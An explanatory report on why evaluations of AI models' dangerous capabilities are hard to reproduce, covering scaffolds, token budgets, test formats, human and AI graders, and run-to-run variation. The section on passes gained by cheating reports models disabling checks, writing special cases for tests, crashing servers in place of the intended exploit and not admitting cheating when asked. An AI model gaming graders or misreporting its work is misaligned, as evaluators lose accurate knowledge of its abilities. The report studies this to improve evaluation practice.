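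Claude Code doesn't outperform other scaffolds on every set of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, has its own default scaffolds, one of which does little more than let the model act, look at the result and act again. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, outperformed those defaults when tested with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On a different set of tasks, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score, but the gain may not be due to Claude Code alone, because CORE-Agent may have suited Opus 4.5 badly.

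Other comparisons found intermediate effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another, so neither scaffold gave a neutral comparison. None of these benchmarks tests attack skills, and the effects could be larger or smaller on benchmarks that do.

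Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far such effects change the ranking of models. They reanalysed about 31,000 attempts from 22 benchmarks, and on the nine from the leaderboard they estimated how well two scaffolds would agree about which models are best, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ran from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Adding more tasks barely helps, for a reason that is visible in their formula for the reliability of a model ranking:

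σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n*_i + σ²_MA/*n*_a + σ²_e/(*n*_i*n*_a))

Here σ²_M is the variance due to real differences between models, σ²_IM is the variance from some models doing better on particular items, σ²_MA is the variance from some models doing better with particular scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. The test has *n*_i items and *n*_a scaffolds. As the number of items grows, the terms divided by *n*_i approach zero, but σ²_MA/*n*_a stays the same. Even infinitely many similar items would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. A rerun in the developer's own scaffold can therefore confirm how that pair performs, but it is weaker evidence of how the model performs with other scaffolds.

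Some apparent scaffold effects are measurement errors. On one leaderboard's airline customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a purpose-built one. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader. The grader had scored only 51 per cent of that scaffold's attempts, against 98 per cent of the other's, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts from the stored records, the overall gap disappeared.

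### Tools and internet access

A test that uses the live internet can change between two teams' runs even if their code is identical. Websites add checks that block automated visitors, and files disappear. The CORE-Bench team had to drop one task because the paper's code downloaded a dataset from an address that no longer worked. Agents may also find the answers online. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases on one benchmark in which an agent found the official answer in a public copy of the dataset or in a paper.

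Failures caused by faulty tools can be mistaken for a lack of ability. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks. With a saved copy of the whole environment, a second team could test agents against the same obstacles, or remove them and see whether the score rises.

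For the password test, the simplest solution is to cut the practice servers off from the internet. This makes the test easier to repeat, but a real attacker could look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, so the score may be too low.

### Token and time limits

There is good evidence that the compute budget strongly affects results in tests of hacking ability. An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or writes, and most evaluations stop it after a fixed number. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only after using more than 10 million. The average attempt cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

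Success rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI suggests, for example, that a model with 5 per cent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. If each doubling between those budgets added the same number of points, the model would cross the 20 per cent threshold of the password test at about 14 million tokens. A developer who stopped testing at 2 million would conclude that the model lacked the ability.

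AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect as a time horizon. Here, a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

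A larger budget is only useful if the scaffold lets the model use it. AISI added compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a long history with a summary, but couldn't say exactly how much of the March result came from the scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used the same simple scaffold, including compaction, for six models on five benchmarks outside security. Raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though the test had only 12 problems. The gain was just 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that people already run with large budgets, and the medical benchmark HealthBench.

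This makes it hard to guess how larger budgets would affect scores on written tests of biological knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench both consist of questions answered without tools, but they gave opposite results. The pattern is clearer for hacking. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues reused from AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

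Budgets are also hard to copy. AISI limited tokens, Irregular limited turns, and other evaluators limit hours or dollars. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a limit of 3.3 hours on one benchmark was equivalent to about 7.3 million tokens, but a faster server would process more tokens in the same time. Dollar figures can be wrong. Liu found that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had counted every token twice in 70 of 134 runs.

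An attempt may end before the model reaches the stated limit. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, at least 92 per cent of attempts on four of the five benchmarks ended this way, and few used up their tokens. A team that copied the token budget but not this rule would be running a different test.

### Repeated attempts, selection and fine-tuning

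An evaluator can let a model submit several answers within one long attempt or restart it from scratch several times. McFadyen and colleagues tried both, and found that letting the model resubmit added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 if it didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an intruder can usually tell whether a password works, but less so for biology, where someone following a procedure might not find out for weeks whether it worked.

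Splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 per cent, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. A test with ten attempts can therefore be easier or harder than a test with one, depending on whether each attempt gets the full budget.

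These figures count a success if any answer was right, which assumes that somebody could recognise the right answer. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and a person, a program or another model picks one, so the result depends on the selector as well as the model under test. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a model as the selector recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

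Fine-tuning is the hardest technique for an outsider to repeat, because it requires the developer's permission. The developer may also have trained the model to work with the developer's own scaffold, as the CORE-Bench team suspects happened with Claude Code. In that case, part of the elicitation is in the model's parameters, and an outsider who writes a new scaffold is at a disadvantage.

### Copying the settings or looking for better ones

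A second team can copy the first team's settings or look for better ones. To test results reproducibility, it should copy them, if it can get them. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not be enough to reproduce the results if the scaffold is private. If the first team's settings were poor, copying them would reproduce an underestimate of the model's capabilities.

The most authoritative guidance on standardising prompts and other generation settings is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators always keep scoring comparable by using the same criteria, rubrics and graders. How strictly they should standardise generation settings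 depends on their aim. To find out what a model is capable of, they may need to adapt the prompt to it, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

A team that is free to try many settings will sometimes get a good score by luck. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding on each server in the password test, and a team tries ten equally good scaffolds, making one attempt per server with each. The best of the ten will score about 18 per cent on average, and it will reach the 20 per cent threshold about a third of the time.

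The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. With 40 servers, that could mean 4, 28 and 8. The final score would be free of the selection effect but very coarse, since each of the eight servers would be worth 12.5 points. Evaluators should also record every change they made, why they made it and how it affected the results. A second team could then see which settings the first had already tried.

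Scoring and generation are less clearly separate for agents. In Liu's airline example, both scaffolds had the same grading rule, but one often prevented the grader from running. The Network formally leaves agent evaluations out of the document, though it says many of the practices apply to them. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

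ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when tracking progress in hacking, so that results stay comparable, while acknowledging that the limit holds models back. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a wide range of budgets, which lets a later team compare scores at the original budget and also see how models perform with larger ones.

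A team with enough access can also do both, first running the original protocol and then, if the scores agree, changing the prompt, scaffold or budget. Any later rise in scores is then much easier to attribute to the new elicitation. The Network recommends something close to the first step when it tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies.

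### Why higher and lower scores mean different things

Suppose an outside team runs the password test with a better scaffold and a limit of 2,000 commands instead of 200, and the model scores 35 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the developer's test. The second test isn't a direct replication, so both scores may be right. But if an attacker could use a similar set-up, the new result refutes the developer's conclusion that the model lacks the ability.

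The reason is that a claim about capability covers many possible set-ups. If *E* is the set of set-ups available to the attacker in the threat model, and *s*(*e*) is the model's true success rate in set-up *e*, then its capability is

*C* = max *s*(*e*), over all *e* in *E*.

Every *s*(*e*) is a lower bound on *C*. Trying another set-up can raise the bound but cannot lower it. On CORE-Bench, the best score with CORE-Agent was 51 per cent, but this was not the limit of what agents could do, because they scored higher with Claude Code.

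A higher score may be spurious because the agent found the answers online, the prompt contained test items, or the team reported the luckiest of many runs. Even if the score is valid, the set-up has to belong in *E*. A score obtained with a scaffold that took experts months to write is weak evidence of what an untrained person could do alone over a weekend, unless that person can download the scaffold.

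A lower score is harder to interpret. If the outside team uses its own scaffold and gets 4 per cent, the most likely explanation may be that its elicitation was weaker. The result can't refute a developer's finding that the model has the ability, and it only slightly supports a finding that it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers of model reports often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the way it was elicited.

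| How the second team ran the test | Its score is higher | Its score is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings as the developer | Chance, an error or an undisclosed difference | Chance, an error or an undisclosed difference |
| New settings | The model can do more than the developer found, if the successes are genuine | Weaker elicitation, or original settings that were tuned too closely to the items |

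Low scores are more informative when the team can show that it tried hard to raise them, for example by reporting that several different scaffolds gave similar results or that the score stopped rising as the budget grew. Neither result is conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may flatten because of a time limit or another feature of the protocol, and that a different scaffold might still do better.

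A conclusion that a model lacks an ability can also become outdated even if the model's parameters don't change. In 2024, AISI listed the release of new agent frameworks among its reasons for retesting a model. Larger budgets also matter more with each generation. For models released over the year before its 2026 analysis, AISI found that hacking horizons grew about 60 per cent faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A budget adequate for one model may therefore be too small for its successor.

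## Test items and graders

A second team can copy the model, prompt, scaffold and budget and still get a different score if it asks different questions or marks the answers differently. Suppose a question about a failed cell culture offers five explanations, two of them correct, and the model identifies only one. With the same knowledge of virology, the model would get no marks if the scoring rule requires every correct option, half a mark if the rule gives partial credit, and quite possibly full marks if the evaluator rewrites the question to have a single correct option.

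### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to troubleshoot the kind of problems virologists meet in the laboratory. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio also excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

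OpenAI's April 2025 model report on o3 used a version of the VCT in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio later tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, in the format it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the two results.

| Test | What the model had to do | o1 | o3 |
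|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 report | Pick one answer | 59% | 59% |
| SecureBio's later test | Identify every correct option | 35% | 44% |

o3's score fell from 59 to 44 per cent, but the format had changed and OpenAI had used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the fall is not a failure of results reproducibility. To test whether OpenAI's result reproduces, a team would have to give o3 the early questions again in the single-answer format. OpenAI stated the format, which helps with methods reproducibility, but a team with only the final questions couldn't repeat the test exactly.

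The comparison between o1 and o3 bears on inferential reproducibility because readers would conclude from OpenAI's figures that o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting, but from SecureBio's that it was clearly better. SecureBio's test was closer to a conceptual replication than a direct one, so the disagreement doesn't mean that OpenAI made an error. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.

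The harder format can separate two similar models more clearly. Suppose every question has five options and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81 per cent of options correctly gets all five right on 0.81^5, or about 35 per cent, of the questions. At 85 per cent, it gets all five right on about 44 per cent. A four-point difference in accuracy on individual options therefore becomes a nine-point difference in the score. Real judgements aren't independent, so this is only an illustration.

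Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. They may be right, but 59 per cent would be a low ceiling for a multiple-choice test unless many of its questions were ambiguous. Chance or the slightly different questions may also have hidden an improvement.

The format also affects comparisons with people. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities, but they answered in the harder format. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they noted that the model had taken the easier version. Evaluators often use expert performance as a rule-out threshold. If that threshold were 22.1 per cent, a model guessing at random on a single-answer test with four options would exceed it, with an average of 25 per cent.

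### Private, altered and shortened tests

Outsiders often can't see the items. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 refers to a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether these questions require a model to recall facts or to plan, or how detailed the answers have to be. A single example, with the hazardous parts blacked out, would show much of this.

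Other tests have familiar names but altered contents. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended test to make it harder and more realistic. Reed and colleagues say OpenAI explained the change clearly. The new version is probably closer to what a real user would ask, since people working in a laboratory don't get a list of possible answers. But its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original, and graders now have to assess free text. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses its own version of CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. CAISI's version combines some of the public tasks with private ones, so an outsider could rerun only the public tasks.

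Evaluators also shorten tests to save money. McCaslin and colleagues ask them to report how many items the full test has and how they chose the subset. The choice of subset can determine whether a new model looks better than the old one. Suppose a test has 100 items. Both models solve the same 60, and neither solves another 20. Of the remaining 20, the old model solves 5 and the new one 15. Their scores on the full test are 65 and 75 per cent. They would tie on a subset drawn only from the 60 items both solve, but would score 25 and 75 per cent on the 20 items that separate them.

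In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed dual-use biology tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk.

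Publishing every item would solve most of these problems, but it could also let later models memorize the answers, because developers train models on text from the internet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping the questions or the answers private reduces this risk. However, outsiders then have to trust the evaluator that the items are sound.

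A reasonable compromise is to publish a representative part of the test and hold back the rest. A second team can use the published items to check that its set-up gives the same score as the original. If a later model does much better on the published items than on equally difficult private ones, the published items were probably in its training data. Some biology items are too hazardous to publish even in part, and evaluators can share those only in confidence.

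### Answer keys and expert graders

For a multiple-choice test, a program compares each answer with a key. Two teams with the same key will give the same marks, but will also repeat any mistakes in it. Each VCT answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the key. It's hard to know which is right, especially since the best models outscore individual experts. McCaslin and colleagues mention biology benchmarks on which scores levelled off well below 100 per cent, probably in part because of errors in the tests. A key can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct answer given in different units.

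Open-ended answers require judgement, so graders usually mark them against a rubric, a written guide to what earns points. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to report who the graders were, how many of them marked each answer, and how they settled disagreements. They also ask whether the grading was blind, meaning that the graders didn't know whether a person or a model had written the answer. In their invented example of good reporting, three experts mark every answer, discuss the 23 per cent on which they differ, and exclude the 7 per cent on which they still can't agree. Excluding answers is defensible, but it may remove the hardest questions, so a second team would need to know which ones the graders dropped.

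The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two graders gave the same mark. This can be misleading when nearly all the answers are bad, because two graders who fail almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

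Suppose two experts mark 100 answers. Both pass 5, both fail 85, and each passes 5 that the other fails, so they agree on 90 per cent. Each passes 10 per cent of the answers, so by chance they would agree on 0.82 of them (0.1 × 0.1 both passed, plus 0.9 × 0.9 both failed). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If they had instead both passed 45 and both failed 45, they would still agree on 90 per cent, but kappa would be 0.80. Dangerous-capability tests that models mostly fail resemble the first case, so "90 per cent agreement" is not very informative by itself.

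Agreement between human graders varies widely. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers graded 237 answers to questions from a software security course and reached a kappa of 0.41. On 365 answers from a second dataset they reached 0.42, and a senior colleague then resolved the differences. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a study based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers reached 0.82 by deciding whether answers met each of a list of specific criteria. With agreement as low as 0.41, a rerun graded by a different security expert could change the score considerably even if the model gave identical answers.

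### Autograders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues used an autograder to score laboratory protocols written by 11 models. Their preliminary work indicated that the autograder matched human experts, but they called for a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

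In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) took 48 stored biology answers that three experts with doctorates had already marked, and had several models grade them under different instructions. They then measured the average gap between each autograder's mark and the experts' average mark. The table gives that gap as a percentage of the marking scale, so lower is better.

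| Autograder | Whole rubric in one prompt | One rubric item at a time | Automatically optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 25.1 |

With only 48 answers, small differences in this table mean little. But the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the first column is too large to be due to chance, and so is the effect of the optimised prompt on GPT-4o. Three research assistants with little biology training were off by 18.7 per cent on average. GPT-4.1 did better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the strictest analysis. These results don't show that the models match experts, which would require knowing how much a single expert's answers typically differ from those of other experts.

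The grading prompt mattered even more on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8 to 43.6 per cent when Dev and colleagues gave it a rubric that a model had rewritten in a more structured form. To repeat the grading, a second team therefore needs more than the autograder's name. It needs the snapshot, full prompt and sampling settings, just as it does for the model under test. The developer can also change which model an alias points to, or retire the autograder.

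Studies outside biology give a mixed picture of how well autograders agree with people:

- In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), the best autograder reached a weighted kappa of 0.886 on 1,200 student answers. Weighted kappa treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a large one. Agreement was highest on the questions that made the simplest cognitive demands.
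- The autograder in *BLUEX v2* reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, below the 0.82 between the two people. Its most common mistake was to pass something that the reviewers had failed.
- *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement rose by about 20 points when graders chose between two marks instead of three. Some of that rise is probably automatic, since there are fewer ways to disagree.

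*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results on short-answer scoring and found no relationship between how easy a task is for people to grade and how well an autograder does on it. Some of the tasks that were easiest for human scorers were the hardest for models. An evaluator therefore has to check the autograder on the actual test, preferably with answers from models as strong as the one being tested. The 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

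An autograder that passes wrong answers inflates scores most when the true score is low. Suppose it fails 10 per cent of correct answers and passes 10 per cent of wrong ones. A model that gets half its answers right will still score 50 per cent, because the errors cancel. A model that gets 10 per cent right will score 18 per cent, because wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one. If a score below 15 per cent is taken to rule out a dangerous capability, these grading errors would reverse the conclusion.

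Autograders can also recognise answers from models of their own family and mark them more generously, according to research cited by McCaslin and colleagues. This could distort a comparison between developers even if the autograder agreed well with experts on average. One remedy, which AISI uses for long written tasks, is a panel of autograders that can come from different families.

### Passes gained by cheating

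For agent tasks, the grader is often a program that checks for a particular result, such as the right password. It applies the same rule every time, but a model can sometimes satisfy the rule without doing the task. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI called this evaluation cheating and distinguished two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring program.

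CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for both, and people confirmed each successful case. The percentages below are minimums, because the tool may have missed some cases.

| Test | How models cheated | Share of transcripts with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
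| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code or wrote special cases for the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it sent an endless stream of random data. The server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so an independent rerun would probably reproduce the false passes along with the real ones.

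Whether such a pass should count depends on the threat model. Crashing a server by flooding it with data is a real attack, but a crude one, and it is no evidence that the model can exploit a subtle flaw. CAISI has since told models that they must use the described vulnerability and that causing the crash any other way counts as a failure. A team that reruns the test under the new rule may get a lower score from the same model.

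Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. CAISI found that every model it checked tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, though no guess succeeded. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to break the rules. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a success achieved by undetected cheating.

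How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) made three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, all from the same runs. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data on several informative long tasks.

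### Rescoring stored transcripts

METR could calculate all three figures without rerunning the model, and an outside team with the transcripts and the grader could do the same without access to the model.

Some evaluators already make this possible. The repository for SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, stores the logs that teams submit with their scores. After users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history, others checked the logs to see how much this had affected the leaderboard, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes. Liu's regrading of the airline customer-service attempts also relied on stored records.

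A second team that applies the original grader to the original transcripts is checking methods reproducibility. If the grader is an AI model (an autograder), a few marks may differ, because a model's output can vary even when its temperature is set to zero. The International Network therefore recommends keeping the autograder's logs as well as those of the model under test. With both, a team can see why each answer got its mark, even if the autograder no longer exists.

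Applying a different grader or scoring rule to stored answers is a reanalysis. It tests whether the conclusion survives a reasonable change in the marking, but it can't show how the model would have answered a different question. For example, a team with o3's stored VCT answers in the harder format could work out its score with partial credit, but not which option it would have picked if asked for only one.

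Rescoring also can't show what the model would have done with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Transcripts from closed-weight models may be incomplete. For instance, UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Developers may be unwilling to share every transcript, since some contain private test items or hazardous answers. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. A random sample chosen by the second team would be better still, because a developer could leave out doubtful cases. If a grader had marked 5 per cent of attempts wrongly, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. For a problem as rare as the Cybench cheating, at 0.3 per cent, the chance would be only about 16 per cent. To find rare cases, CAISI has AI models screen the transcripts and people check those the models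 flag.

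## Run-to-run variation and when two scores agree

Two teams can use the same model, items, settings and grader and still get different scores, because a model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperatures into twelve set-ups, and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks. Within each set-up, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart.

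Anyone comparing a rerun with a developer's result therefore has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a score *z*_i, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*_i = exp(*z*_i/*T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. The software then picks a token at random according to the probabilities. A lower temperature favours the leading token. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature of 1, they have 69 and 31 per cent at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

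The random picks come from a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the picks. If the probabilities shift slightly, the same pick can land on a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such shifts can significantly affect the text at temperatures above zero.

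Setting the temperature to zero to reduce the variation can change the score itself. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, a model solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 per cent at zero. The scores didn't become more stable either, and for another model the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general reason not to change the temperature. Suppose a model answers one true/false question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answer to each question varies less between runs, but its success rates differ more between questions, so the score depends more on which questions are in the test. If the original success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, setting the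 temperature to zero would triple the variance between questions.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

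Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes varying answers mainly to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control. The paper argues that a common explanation, that a graphics chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, because repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives identical results.

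These rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied for most likely, but once one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The answers all shared their first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

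When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Only the developer can apply such a fix to a closed-weight model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes batch effects as a problem for evaluations that assume repeatable answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites research in which local copies of models behaved repeatably once researchers controlled the seeds, batch sizes and settings, while commercial services often added variation.

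Agents are especially sensitive to small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. The model reads the output of each command before choosing the next, so a different early command can lead the two runs to try different solutions.

### Variation between runs and between items

Scores also vary because a test contains only some of the questions that an evaluator could have asked. Miller separates this from the variation between runs. Let *B* be the variance between items, which measures how much the model's true success rate differs from one item to another. Let *W* be the average variance within an item, which measures how much repeated attempts at the same item differ. For *n* unrelated items and *K* runs, the variance of the average score is

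(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

More runs reduce only the second term. Once *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*, further runs hardly help, and the evaluator needs more items.

In the password test, the model succeeded in 40 of 400 attempts on 40 servers. It may always break into the same four servers and never into the others. Its score would then be 10 per cent in every run, but a new set of 40 servers might include none that it can break into, or eight. Or it may have a one-in-ten chance on every server, in which case the score from a single run would vary with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, but a new set of servers would make little difference. Average accuracy can't distinguish these two kinds of failure, as Princeton University's comment on NIST's draft guidance points out. An evaluator has to run each item more than once to tell them apart.

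### Accuracy on the test and on similar items

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in its February 2026 publication AI 800-3. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the fixed set of items in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential items similar to those. The 95 per cent margins of error are

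- benchmark accuracy: 1.96 × √(*W* / (*nK*))
- generalized accuracy: 1.96 × √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*).

If a developer's model scores 44 per cent on 100 items, the total variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246. If the within-item variance *W* is 0.08, subtracting it leaves a *B* of about 0.166.

| Runs per item | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
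|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.5 points | ±9.7 points |
| 10 | ±1.8 points | ±8.2 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±8.0 points |

A rerun on the same items tests benchmark accuracy, but a claim about danger usually concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers will also face targets outside the benchmark. Two teams could therefore agree to within a point that a model scores 44 per cent and still know its broader ability only to within about eight points.

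Evaluators often report a single margin of error without saying which quantity it refers to. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, warns that the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and showed that a generalized linear mixed model can narrow the margins for generalized accuracy. This method estimates each item's difficulty along with each AI model's ability, but it requires additional assumptions about the items.

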